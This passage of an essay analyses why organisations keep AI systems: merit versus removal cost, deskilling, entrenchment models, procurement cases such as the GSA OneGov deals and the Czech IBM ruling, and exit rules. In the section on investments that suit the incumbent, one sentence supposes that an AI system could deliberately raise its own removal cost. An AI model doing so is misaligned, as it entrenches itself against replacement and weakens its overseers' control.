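Other studies have not found the same decline. In the Norwegian trial, neither group of endoscopists was significantly worse after giving up the software than before trying it, although some of the less experienced ones did few examinations in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms for three years, and found no decline in detection in the other rooms. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas their own endoscopists had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. *Augmentation or erosion?*,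 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

Suppose, though, that the Polish fall was real and that the AI caused it. A patient who arrives next week will be treated by the doctors as they are now, and they do better with the software (25.3%) than without it (22.4%). That is a reason to count the software's advantage as merit. But an equal start would mean comparing the centre's staff, who are practised at working with AI, with staff who are equally practised at working without it. The nearest available figure for the second group is the old rate of 28.4%, and the software has no advantage over that.

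The lost skill is then mainly a removal cost, because doctors can relearn it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, note that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, but perform worse in the meantime, which can be dangerous in medicine or aviation. The hospital would pay for retraining once, and doctors would miss some patients' polyps until they recovered the skill. If Pedersen and colleagues are right that the effect fades, this removal cost is modest. It would be much higher for doctors who trained with AI from the start, since they have no earlier skill to recover.

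The same problem can distort trials of the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in those trials used AI for some patients and worked unaided for others, using AI may have lowered their unaided detection rate, and part of the measured benefit would come from that decline. An equal-start trial would need a comparison group of doctors who had not been using AI.

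The comparison leaves open who should pay to maintain the old skill. Doctors who always work unaided maintain it through their ordinary work, but a hospital that uses AI has to maintain it deliberately, for example with the periods of "AI-off" practice that van de Sande and colleagues recommend. This practice has to continue for as long as the hospital uses the software. A hospital that wants its doctors to be able to work without the software should therefore count the practice as one of the software's running costs, which lowers the software's merit. Relearning the skill may also not stay possible, because once the last people able to teach it have retired, a hospital can't restore it quickly, however much it spends on retraining.

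### An advantage that depends on a rebuilt workplace

Organisations that keep a system for a long time tend to rearrange their work to suit it. Suppose the hospital's assistant sped up the front desk, so the hospital turned three of its five triage rooms into treatment rooms. If nurses now had to work without the assistant, patients would queue for the two remaining triage rooms.

The queue shows, in one sense, how good the assistant is. The assistant let the department run with fewer rooms, and the hospital uses the space saved to treat more people, a real benefit that will continue every year. But the nurses are being compared with the assistant in a building designed for it, and they might cope perfectly well in the old one.

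An equal start would give the nurses a building that suits them as well as the present one suits the assistant. Suppose nurses alone would be worth 60,000 a year with two rooms and 115,000 with five, and that giving up the three treatment rooms would cost the hospital 25,000 a year. The nurses' merit in their own building is then 90,000 a year, and the assistant's is 100,000. The assistant is still better, but only by 10,000. If the hospital switched it off tomorrow, it would lose 40,000 a year, of which 30,000 is due to the layout. The builders' bill for restoring the rooms and the disruption while they work are removal costs.

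This calculation requires an estimate of how valuable nurses would be in a building that no longer exists. Records from before the conversion would help, as would results from a similar hospital that never converted. There may be no such evidence for a new AI product, because nobody has yet built a department around it. Planners know the present layout well but can only imagine the alternative, so they can easily underrate it.

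It is also unclear how much of the surroundings the equal-start comparison should include. If ambulance crews and neighbouring hospitals have all adopted the assistant's urgency codes, a hospital that drops the assistant will have to translate every handover, whatever new software it uses. This extra work is permanent and counts against the rival's merit if the hospital switches alone, but if all the hospitals switched together, they would only have to change codes once. The result therefore depends on whether one organisation is switching or all of them, and whoever runs the comparison has to specify which.

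### Transition costs in the comparison of bids

When a contract ends, a buyer often invites bids and chooses the one with the best value for money. The evaluators may add the cost of switching suppliers to each rival's bid but not to the incumbent's. The incumbent then "wins on value", and people take this to mean that its product is the best. The problem predates modern AI. Cabral and Greenstein (1990) addressed it for government purchases of computers in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*.

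In the running example, moving to the rival worth 130,000 a year costs 80,000 and gains only 60,000 over a two-year contract, so keeping the assistant is better by 20,000. If the hospital will need a triage product for only two years, this calculation is correct, and ignoring the cost of moving would waste the hospital's money.

The sum does not measure quality, because the rival is better by 30,000 in every year of the contract. A neighbouring hospital that has no triage software, and would pay the same to install either product, should buy the rival. If its director hears only that the assistant won a competitive tender on value, he or she may buy the worse product. The evaluators could prevent this by publishing each bid's value with and without the cost of moving.

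The sum is also wrong for the buyer if the rival's price already includes the migration, because adding a separate charge counts that cost twice.

A less obvious mistake is to compare the whole cost of moving with the gain from a single short contract. Suppose the hospital repeats the two-year tender five times and the rival keeps its lead. Each time, the assistant wins because moving would gain the hospital 60,000 but cost 80,000. After ten years the hospital has given up 300,000 to avoid spending 80,000. It would have paid to move only once, so the evaluators should have counted the rival's advantage for as long as they expected it to last. That may be less than ten years for AI products, but it won't necessarily match the length of the contract.

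### When the buyer's own contract excludes the rivals

These sums include the cost of moving regardless of how it arose. For public buyers in the European Union, however, its origin can determine whether they may award a contract without competition. *Česká republika* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-578/23, concerns the Czech tax authority's information system, which is not an AI system but raises the same issue.

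In 1992 the Czech finance ministry signed a contract with an IBM company that led to the system and left IBM with the rights to its source code. The tax authority later took over from the ministry, and in 2016 it gave IBM's Czech company a maintenance contract worth about 1.3 million euros without inviting other bids. EU law allowed this if exclusive rights meant only one supplier could do the work. The Czech competition authority decided the tax authority did not qualify, because the ministry's own contract had created the exclusivity.

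The tax authority replied that only IBM could have supplied the system in 1992, and that it could not have collected taxes without maintenance. A later judgment of the Czech Supreme Administrative Court (Nejvyšší správní soud), *8 As 314/2021-123* (2025), gives more of the authority's argument. The authority had tried to end its dependence on IBM in 2015, but IBM answered that it was not considering transferring the rights within the next three years. The tax authority also argued that a new system would waste the money invested in the old one, and that the authority would have to run both for a time. Running both is a real removal cost, but the past investment is a sunk cost and gives no reason to keep the old system.

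The Court of Justice ruled on 9 January 2025 that a public buyer may not rely on a supplier's exclusive rights to avoid open competition if the reason for those rights is attributable to the buyer (*Česká republika*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). National courts must consider the circumstances of the original contract and everything relevant up to the time when the buyer chose how to award the later one. The exclusivity can be attributable to a buyer that did not need to create it, or that had "real and reasonable means from an economic point of view" to end it. The buyer need not have intended to restrict competition.

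The judges did not decide whether the tax authority had broken the law. EU procurement rules did not apply to the Czech Republic in 1992, so signing the original contract did not by itself make the exclusivity attributable to the authority. They left it to the Czech court to determine whether the authority could reasonably have freed itself between May 2004, when the country joined the EU, and March 2016. The Supreme Administrative Court then annulled the earlier decisions against the tax authority and sent the case back to the competition authority.

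None of this required anyone to judge how good IBM's work was. If only one supplier can do a job, that supplier is the best available by default, and winning the contract repeatedly is not evidence of merit. The Czech authority eventually got another supplier for the same system. Generální finanční ředitelství's *Prováděcí smlouva č. 5*, a contract for upgrades in 2025 and 2026 under a framework agreement of May 2024, is with Eviden.

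## How a system kept on merit becomes one kept for its removal cost

An organisation can choose a system on merit and later keep it because it is costly to remove, as the Czech tax authority may have done with its IBM system. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, because the organisation keeps renewing the system while its merit and removal cost change.

An incumbent can lose its lead because a better alternative appears, the incumbent degrades, the task changes, or someone discovers a fault. A new triage product raises v_A, the value of the best alternative. A supplier that alters the model's weights or raises the fee may lower v_I, the value of the incumbent. If the hospital opens a children's ward, an assistant that learned from adult patients may fall behind a product that has always handled both adults and children.

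Discovering a fault in a system does not change the system's merit. The Epic Sepsis Model was already missing most patients with sepsis before the academic centre measured its performance. A hospital that has not yet discovered such a fault may wrongly believe it is keeping the system on merit. Once it knows about the fault and knows that something better exists, only the removal cost can justify keeping the system.

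The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), asks government agencies to decide, where practicable, what would lead them to stop using an AI system. It mentions changes in costs, agency needs, vendors' requirements and model performance. It does not list the arrival of a better product, though it separately recommends periodically evaluating a system's comparative effectiveness.

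### An example over time

Suppose that the hospital's assistant is the best product when the hospital installs it, worth 5,000 dollars a year more than the best rival. The rival then gains 10,000 a year on it. In thousands of dollars, the merit gap after t years is

10t − 5

The removal cost also grows. It starts at 20,000 and rises by 16,000 a year. With a two-year horizon, the yearly share C/H is

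10 + 8t

The assistant stops being the best after six months, when the merit gap reaches zero. But the hospital should replace it only when the gap exceeds the yearly share of the removal cost, which happens after seven and a half years (10t − 5 = 10 + 8t gives t = 7.5). For the seven years in between, the hospital keeps a second-best assistant because it is costly to remove. Every renewal follows the rule, but the hospital gives up 245,000 dollars of value over those years.

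If the removal cost had stayed at its starting level, the hospital would have switched after a year and a half and given up only 5,000. If C/H grows by g thousand a year, the hospital switches after 15/(10 − g) years.

| Yearly growth of C/H (dollars) | Time until replacement | Value given up by then (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 years | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 3 years | about 31,000 |
| 8,000 | 7.5 years | 245,000 |
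| 9,000 | 15 years | about 1,051,000 |
| 10,000 or more | never | grows without limit |

In the last row, the removal cost rises at least as fast as the rival improves, so the rival's advantage never becomes large enough to justify removal. In the rows above it, raising g only from 8,000 to 9,000 doubles the wait.

The rule uses today's removal cost and ignores how much it will rise. A hospital that foresaw both trends would switch much earlier, because each year of delay adds 16,000 to the cost of a move it will make anyway. A longer horizon would also lead it to switch earlier. If the hospital counted ten years of benefits, C/H would be 2 + 1.6t, and it would replace the assistant after ten months.

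### Why removal cost grows with use

Each month of use adds corrections and connections that the hospital would have to rebuild or do without if it removed the assistant. New staff learn the work with the assistant already there, and staff may also lose some of their skill at working without it.

Organisations also tend to give a system more tasks once it is in place. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) model this by assuming that systems with higher scores receive more tasks. A system's score is its quality divided by its cost, plus a bonus for how well it fits the tools and routines around it. If that fit improves with the share of tasks the system already handles, a system with a lasting advantage will receive a growing share. For example, a hospital that uses an assistant for triage might then use it for discharge letters because it already has access to the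 records. To remove the assistant, the hospital would then have to find a replacement for both tasks.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can make the growing cost of removal hard to notice. Kjell Carlsson, the Gartner analyst, told IT Brew that agents are easy and cheap to start, partly because suppliers usually subsidise their use. Departments therefore start their own, and the IT staff have to maintain them. Some companies are building thousands of agents without an agreed way to list them. A company that doesn't know which agents depend on a supplier can't estimate what leaving would cost.

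Removal cost grows steadily in the example, but in practice it can also level off or fall. Nurses need to learn the assistant's habits only once. When a supplier withdraws a model, as OpenAI did with one that Tursio used, the customer has to rewrite its prompts and may make them easier to move next time.

### Investments that suit the incumbent

Many of the things that make a system hard to remove also make it work better. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989), a well-known corporate finance paper, models the same problem with people. In the model, managers invest their company's money in assets that are worth more under them than under any replacement. The paper also gives the example of a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can easily understand.

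In the model, a manager decides how much to invest, I, in a line of business that he or she knows well. Before the manager's pay, the company is worth

α × B(I) − p × I

where α is the manager's ability, B(I) is the profit per unit of ability and p is the cost of each unit of investment. B rises with I, but more and more slowly. The best available replacement has a lower α and cannot recover money the company has already invested. The board sets the manager's pay after the investment, and pays more the further profits under the manager exceed what they would be under the replacement.

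Suppose that if the company invests I million dollars, it is worth 20√I − I million under the manager and 16√I − I million under the replacement. Its value under the manager is highest when it invests 100 million. It is then worth 100 million under the manager and 60 million under the replacement. But suppose the manager owns a fifth of the shares and receives half of the difference between the two values as pay. The manager then does best by investing 196 million, which makes the company worth only 84 million under the manager and 28 million under the replacement. Firing the manager would therefore cost 56 million instead of 40 million, and the manager's pay rises from 20 million to 28 million.

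The board is right to keep the manager at that point, because he or she is better at running the company as it now stands. This resembles the case of the hospital that converted its triage rooms, where the assistant looked better because the building suited it. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the board may also tolerate some shortfall in profits before it fires a manager. That tolerance delays replacement, as a removal cost does, but it comes from weak oversight, and better oversight would end it.

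Such investments can have value. In the example, the first 100 million makes the company more valuable and also makes the manager harder to replace. Only the remaining 96 million is wasteful. Shleifer and Vishny think that most investments that build on a manager's strengths probably maximise the company's value. They add that shareholders can lose even from a worthwhile investment, because it lets the manager demand a larger share of the proceeds.

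An AI vendor is in a similar position when it advises a customer on how to integrate its product. The customer supplies much of the money and staff time for the integration, and the vendor can charge more at renewal if the integration works only with its product. As with the manager, the integration may still be worth having, so a hospital can't conclude that its supplier is entrenching itself just because the supplier recommends a close connection to the records system.

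Unlike a manager, who controls the company's budget, a vendor has to persuade the customer to spend. The vendor may also pay for some of the integration, which gives it a reason not to build too much. The hospital's own staff can fit the original model more closely. An engineer whose job depends on knowing the present assistant may prefer connections that only that assistant can use. In principle, an AI system that influences such decisions could also raise its own removal cost on purpose.

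### Increasing returns to adoption

A system can also become harder to replace because other organisations use it. The economist Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The payoff from a technology is a fixed value plus an amount that grows with the number of people who have already adopted it. People with different preferences arrive in a random order and choose between two technologies. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer the other choose the leader, so a few chance decisions early on can settle the outcome.

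Suppose a triage product is worth an extra 1,000 dollars a year to a hospital for every neighbouring hospital that uses it, because hospitals with the same product can share advice and trained staff. On its own, product A is worth 100,000 dollars a year and product B is worth 110,000. If fifteen neighbours use A and none uses B, a new hospital would get 115,000 from A and 110,000 from B, so it chooses A. If all sixteen hospitals used B, each would get 125,000.

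The new hospital has no old system to remove, so removal cost doesn't affect its choice. Like the shared urgency codes, A's popularity counts as merit for a hospital that decides alone, though B would be the better choice if both products had the same number of users. The fifteen existing users also face a removal cost, and they would need to agree on a move before they could benefit from B.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's equation to people who delegate work to AI. The payoff from delegating, when n people do so, is

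U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n

Here P(n) is the quality of the results, C is each user's effort (not the removal cost), and r is the benefit each user gets from every additional person who works the same way. In Arthur's model, the first term does not depend on adoption, but Hila has quality fall as adoption grows, because undetected errors spread and people become worse at evaluating results. In the formula, quality falls from the first user onwards, although Hila writes that it can rise at first and fall only after a threshold.

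Delegation becomes more attractive with each new user as long as r is larger than the quality lost per new user divided by C. Suppose P(n) = 100 − n, C = 10 and r = 0.15. With no other users, the payoff is 10. With 50 users, quality has fallen by half, but the payoff has risen to 12.5. If r were 0.05, the payoff would instead fall from 10 to 7.5.

In the first case, wide use makes the results worse but gives people more reason to keep delegating, which Hila calls "delegation lock-in". Careful users would prefer to check the AI's work, but checking puts them behind colleagues who skip it. Each person therefore gains by not checking, even though everyone might be better off if everyone checked. Hila notes that this could become unstable once enough errors accumulate. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how quality changes with adoption or how large r is.

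### Low entry prices and the one-dollar deals

Klemperer's pattern of bargains followed by higher prices does not have to make customers worse off overall. If the triage supplier expects to overcharge the hospital by 30,000 a year for four years, competition for the contract could push it to offer discounts of up to 120,000 at the start. The hospital loses if it does not foresee the later prices, or if it stays with the supplier after a much better product appears. One director may also get the discount and leave the next director to pay the higher fees.

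In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced several very cheap AI deals under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise would cost each agency one dollar for a year, including training for employees (GSA, 2025). Six days later GSA announced Anthropic's Claude at the same price for up to a year, and said that Anthropic would help agencies build it into their work (GSA, 2025). Google's Gemini cost 47 cents per agency (GSA, 2025). The earlier list price of ChatGPT Enterprise was 191 dollars per user per year, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid 191,000 dollars a year.

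According to GSA, the AI deals had expanded access to the tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees by September 2026. Far fewer may use them regularly.

Some procurement experts expect the deals to lock agencies in. In an opinion article for Federal News Network, the lawyer Michael Garland compares them with the government's dependence on Microsoft, which sells the Department of Veterans Affairs $930 million of software a year. He predicts that agencies will find it hard to leave because much of what an AI system accumulates will not work on another supplier's platform. He also expects employees to grow attached to the tools.

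Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, thinks the dependence comes more from habit than from technology. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she argues that agencies will have lost their bargaining power by the time they renew. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, filed formal protests against the deals, arguing that they would lock agencies in. The Government Accountability Office dismissed the protests for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on his argument.

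The renewals so far only partly support these forecasts. Prices have risen, as a GSA official said they eventually would in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), but not to the full commercial rate. Under the new ChatGPT agreement, which runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028, agencies pay half the normal price for what they use, with no minimum order. OpenAI is also waiving its usual licence fee of 15 dollars per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

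Anthropic's new terms take 40% off the price of usage, also with no minimum, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Google has extended its 47-cent price until 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. It is hard to say how much more agencies will pay, because their bills now depend on usage, and Gartner warns that such costs are difficult to predict.

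The low prices also made it cheaper to find out which assistant was best, a benefit the forecasts tend to leave out. An agency could try all three for 2.47 dollars. GSA says it launched the deals because agencies wanted to test the technology before committing to long purchases. Agencies that compared the assistants may be renewing on merit, but those that tried only one have less evidence of its merit, and their employees have had a year to get used to it. The end of OpenAI's discount in 2028 will be a better test of the forecasts, because by then agencies will have had more than three years to build around the product.

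### Practices that keep removal cost down

A company that keeps its own test cases can check a new model much faster. At the software company 6sense, staff test each agent in seven areas. Kimberly Bloomston, who runs product and technology there, told IT Brew that these tests turn a change of model from "a leap of faith into a regression test", a check that what worked before still works. M-25-22 similarly tells agencies to use their own test data in independent evaluations and says vendors should not have access to it.

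Such tests take work to maintain, and they may favour the model already in use. Staff who write them while using one model will tend to test what it does well and treat its style of answer as correct. Old tests can also miss a change in the task. A hospital whose test cases predate its children's ward would learn little from them about how a rival model handles children's cases. Bloomston also counts a company's evaluation history among the things that are hardest to move, since past scores describe the old model.

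An organisation that uses several suppliers already has an alternative running. GSA's chatbot let employees choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. An industry group, the Center for Procurement Advocacy, wants agencies to run many models under common security and billing terms, and to be able to move data and software from one model to another. Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) describes the proposal as a way to reduce lock-in.

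An organisation with several suppliers has to test and approve each of them, and its staff have to learn more than one system. It may also lose bulk discounts. If it connects the models through a common platform, that platform can itself become expensive to remove. A hospital that used three AI models through one company's software could change models easily but might find it hard to leave that company.

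Exportable memory lets a customer take its records to a new supplier. Garland points out that owning data is different from being able to use it. Chats and documents move easily, but a fine-tuned model (one that has had extra training on the customer's data) does not run on another company's platform, and neither do agents that depend on one platform's tools. Exporting the underlying records would let a rival train its own model, but the customer would have to pay for that training. An export also creates another copy of sensitive records to protect, and it may pass on the old model's habits.

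### Rules on leaving a supplier

M-25-22 is meant to limit removal cost before an agency signs a contract. Where applicable, contracts must include terms that reduce the risk that switching will become too expensive. These terms can require the vendor to pass on knowledge, make data and models portable, give the agency rights to code written under the contract, and be open about prices. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on how to transfer data and anything derived from it.

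The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after 3 April, and extensions made after that September date. GSA announced the one-dollar deals seven to eight weeks earlier. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, such as the classified networks from which the Defense Department removed Claude.

M-25-22 was still current policy in late October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a GSA contract clause for language models also took effect on 19 October. The clause requires contractors to let agencies export government data in open or standard formats and bars them from imposing restrictions that seriously hinder migration. Contractors must usually give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model.

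The clause also requires contractors to delete government data and custom parts, including fine-tuned weights, when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. This protects confidential information, but it can destroy what a system learned from years of corrections. An agency that wants to reuse that learning has to arrange it before the contract ends.

If GSA terminates a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may owe part of the cost of decommissioning the system. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause caps this liability at 25% of the order's value. On a $100,000 order, the contractor would pay at most $25,000, and the agency would pay the rest.

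In the European Union, the Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch providers since 12 September 2025. The Act defines these services broadly enough to include much hosted AI software. Providers can require at most two months' notice, and then normally have 30 days to complete the transition, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, they may charge only their own costs for the switch, and after that they may not charge for it at all.

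These rules eliminate only part of the removal cost. The Data Act does not count early termination penalties as switching charges, so a customer that leaves early may still owe one. Providers can also withhold their own trade secrets and intellectual property, which may include much of what makes a trained model useful. The customer still has to retrain its staff and test the replacement. Providers that can no longer charge for switching may recover the cost through higher ordinary fees, which customers who never leave would also pay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the switching rules for older contracts that cover custom-made services, which are often the hardest to replace.

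The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, also requires banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU to have exit strategies for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. For example, a bank that relies on a hosted AI model to detect fraud would have to identify alternatives, prepare a plan for moving to them, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

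DORA mainly covers what happens if a supplier fails or its service gets worse. A bank could therefore have a good emergency plan and still never compare its working system with better products. Maintaining the plan also costs money every year, even if the bank never uses it. But a bank that has rehearsed its exit knows its removal cost much better than one that has only guessed.

### Generic and specific integration

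All these measures work best when an organisation avoids building too closely around one product, but the looser fit can make the system less useful. A generic connection might send the triage assistant only the nurse's note, because every product accepts text. A connection built for one product might also send laboratory results in the form that product handles best, so that the assistant sorts patients more accurately.

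To estimate what this choice is worth in the earlier example, suppose generic integration makes any triage product worth 6,000 dollars a year less to the hospital but stops the removal cost from growing. Suppose also that the rival is a single product that keeps improving, so the hospital needs to switch only once. The hospital then replaces its assistant after 1.5 years instead of 7.5.

| Cost over 7.5 years (dollars) | Specific integration | Generic integration |
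|---|---|---|
| Value given up before switching | 245,000 | 5,000 |
| Removal cost paid | 140,000 | 20,000 |
| Lower performance | 0 | 45,000 |
| **Total if the rival improves** | **385,000** | **70,000** |
| **Total if no rival ever catches up** | **0** | **45,000** |

Generic integration saves the hospital 315,000 if the rival improves as expected and costs it 45,000 if no rival ever catches up. It is worthwhile on average if the chance of such a rival is more than one in eight. AI products improve quickly, so that chance may well be higher. But if generic integration cut performance by 40,000 a year, the loss would come to 300,000 over the period. It would then save only 60,000 if the rival improved as expected, and the hospital would need to be about 83% sure of the rival appearing for generic integration to be worthwhile.

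The loss of performance can be small. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advises companies to split agents into simple parts and write precise prompts, because different models are then more likely to behave alike. Tursio restored its results on GPT-4.1 with explicit formatting rules, and such clear instructions can help any model. Fine-tuning is harder to replace with something generic, so 6sense keeps it to a minimum.

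Shleifer and Vishny describe a similar compromise inside companies. Head offices often limit how much each division may invest, or demand a higher return than the company's cost of capital, partly to stop managers from entrenching themselves. These limits also block some good projects, and a hospital that banned all product-specific connections would lose some useful ones in the same way. It could instead allow a connection when the benefit over the assistant's expected life exceeds the cost of building it plus the amount it adds to the removal cost. Suppose sending laboratory results in the product's own format is worth 6,000 a year for three years, and the connection costs 5,000 to build and adds 8,000 to the removal cost. The hospital should build it, because the benefit of 18,000 exceeds the total cost of 13,000.

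## How to tell which reason is keeping a system in place

A hospital director may take yearly renewals of the same triage assistant as evidence that it is the best product available. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the assistant would cost to remove.

Suppose an outsider knows only that the assistant's advantage over its best rival is somewhere between −10 and +10 thousand dollars a year, with every value equally likely. The hospital looks one year ahead, so it replaces the assistant only if the rival is better by more than the removal cost, C. It therefore keeps the assistant whenever the advantage is between −C and +10, a range of length 10 + C. The assistant is the best product in the part of that range above zero, which has length 10. For any C up to 10, the chance that a kept system is the best one is

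10 / (10 + C)

| Removal cost (dollars) | Chance that a kept system is the best | Average advantage of a kept system (dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5,000 |
| 2,500 | 80% | 3,750 |
| 5,000 | 67% | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0 |

Before hearing about the renewal, the outsider would have put the chance that the assistant is the best at 50%. If removal is free, the renewal proves that it is the best. If removal costs $10,000, the hospital would keep even the worst assistant in the range, so the renewal is no evidence that the assistant is good.

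A long record of renewals is not necessarily better evidence than a short one that an assistant is the best. If the assistant's advantage stays the same every year, the hospital faces the same choice each time, and the tenth renewal adds no evidence beyond the first. If products often change rank, a longer record can make it less likely that the assistant is the best. Suppose half of all hospitals can switch for free, the other half would have to pay 10,000, and the assistant's advantage changes at random each year. After one renewal, the chance that a hospital's assistant is the best is 67%. After five in a row, it is only 52%, because nearly all the hospitals that could switch for free have done so, and 97% of those still using their original assistant would have to pay. Real products do not change rank at random every year, but an outsider still needs some idea of the removal cost before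 drawing conclusions from a system's age.

### Past choices and lasting preferences

Economists faced the same difficulty when they studied employment. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Losing a job may itself make the next one harder to find, and this effect of the past on the present is called state dependence. Or some people may always have been more likely to be out of work, and this lasting difference explains both years. James Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the second case "spurious" state dependence, because the past seems to have an effect when it has none.

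A hospital with many elderly patients may renew its triage assistant every year because it works particularly well for them. Another hospital may renew the same assistant because replacing it would now be expensive. If the second hospital had bought a rival assistant first, it would be renewing that one today.

Heckman uses urns of red and black balls to explain the problem. Suppose each hospital draws a ball from its own urn every year and renews if the ball is red. In one version, the hospitals have different mixtures of balls and put back every ball they draw. A hospital that has renewed four times will probably renew again, because its record suggests that its urn is mostly red, but the renewals have not changed the mixture. In another version, all the hospitals start with the same mixture, and each red ball drawn adds more red balls to the urn, so one renewal makes the next more likely.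 Both versions produce hospitals with long runs of renewals, so someone who only counts each hospital's renewals cannot tell which process was at work.

Heckman adds a version in which the mixture changes by chance, regardless of what the hospital draws. This could represent a hospital whose patients slowly change. Recent renewals then predict the next one better than old renewals do, so past choices appear to affect later ones even though they don't.

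The remedy is to follow the same hospitals over many years and allow for each one's underlying tendency to renew. Otherwise, the analysis exaggerates the effect of past choices. Heckman applied a similar method to the employment of married women. He found that, for women past their childbearing years, having worked before made working now more likely even after he allowed for lasting differences between them, though cruder methods greatly overstated the effect.

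Removal cost is only one cause of state dependence, the effect of a past choice on the present one. Using a product can also change what staff like, and four years of corrections can make it better at the job. This is why an equal-start comparison gives the rival those corrections too. Evidence of state dependence rules out lasting preference as the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that the system is costly to remove.

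### Comparing new customers with old ones

People choosing a system for the first time have no existing system to keep. If they have the same options as existing customers and otherwise resemble them, their choices show roughly what existing customers would choose if they were starting again.

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser applied this idea to the health plans of 9,185 Harvard employees. The traditional plan, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, fell from 62% of enrollees in 1980 to 30.4% in 1986 as rival plans grew. The rival plans grew mainly by attracting new employees. Only about 3% of employees changed plan in a typical year, so the shift was not mainly due to employees moving to plans they preferred.

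Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared employees who first chose a plan in 1985 or 1986 with employees who first chose one before 1980. They made the comparison within age groups because older employees liked the traditional plan more and new employees tended to be younger.

| Age | Share of new enrollees in the traditional plan | Share of pre-1980 enrollees in the traditional plan |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
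| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Depending on age, the earlier enrollees were roughly two to four times as likely as new enrollees to have the traditional plan. They would have had to change plans more than ten times as often as they did for their choices to come close to those of new enrollees.

Some of this difference may have been a sensible response to what members would lose by leaving. Members of the traditional plan could choose their own doctor, and moving to a rival plan might have meant giving that doctor up. In 1985 the university added a cheaper version of the traditional plan, with the same free choice of doctor but a higher deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurance does). 466 members of the traditional plan moved to it, and old and new enrollees chose it at almost the same rate. Many members were evidently willing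 to change plans when the change was small, although Samuelson and Zeckhauser think the new plan's familiarity also helped.

Comparing new customers with existing ones works only if the options or people's preferences have changed since the existing customers chose. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied a retirement scheme for teachers, which let members change how they split their future contributions between two funds once a year for free. Only 28% of surveyed members had ever done so. But new members mostly split their money much as existing members of the same age did, so the comparison could not show whether existing members were satisfied or had never reconsidered. The new members' choices were not a good guide to which split was best, either. Only one in three surveyed members thought their first choice had been an informed one, and one in four called it a guess.

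For triage software, a researcher could compare hospitals that bought a product this year with hospitals that bought one four years ago. Suppose 50% of the earlier buyers still use product A, but only 20% of new buyers choose it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, past choices explain the 30-point difference. But the earlier buyers may have older records systems that work better with A, in which case many of them would choose A again even if switching were free. The researcher would have to compare hospitals with similar records systems, just as Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared employees of similar ages.

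### Making everyone choose again

The economist Ben Handel had a better opportunity when a large American firm changed its health plans. *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (Handel, 2014) summarises his study, published the year before, which followed about 8,000 of the firm's employees for six years. In the middle of that period, the firm replaced most of its plans and required every employee to choose again, with no default. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, while plan prices changed considerably.

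The forced choice showed which plans employees wanted when they had no default. Handel could then see how many switched plans when prices changed. He also compared two groups of about 1,500 new employees who were almost identical in characteristics such as age and income but had joined a year apart. In the later group's first year, the most comprehensive coverage became 2,000 dollars more expensive relative to the other plans. That year, a much smaller share of the later group than of the earlier group had this coverage, because many in the earlier group already had it as their default.

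Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year, using a model that accounted for their health and attitudes to risk. He counts both the failure to reconsider and the cost of switching as inertia, so the removal cost may be only part of that sum.

More switching would not necessarily have helped these employees. Handel calculated that cutting inertia by three quarters would have made them worse off by over 100 dollars per family a year, because healthy people would have left the comprehensive plans and premiums would have risen for those who stayed. This result depends on the fact that, in insurance, the cost of serving customers varies greatly with who they are.

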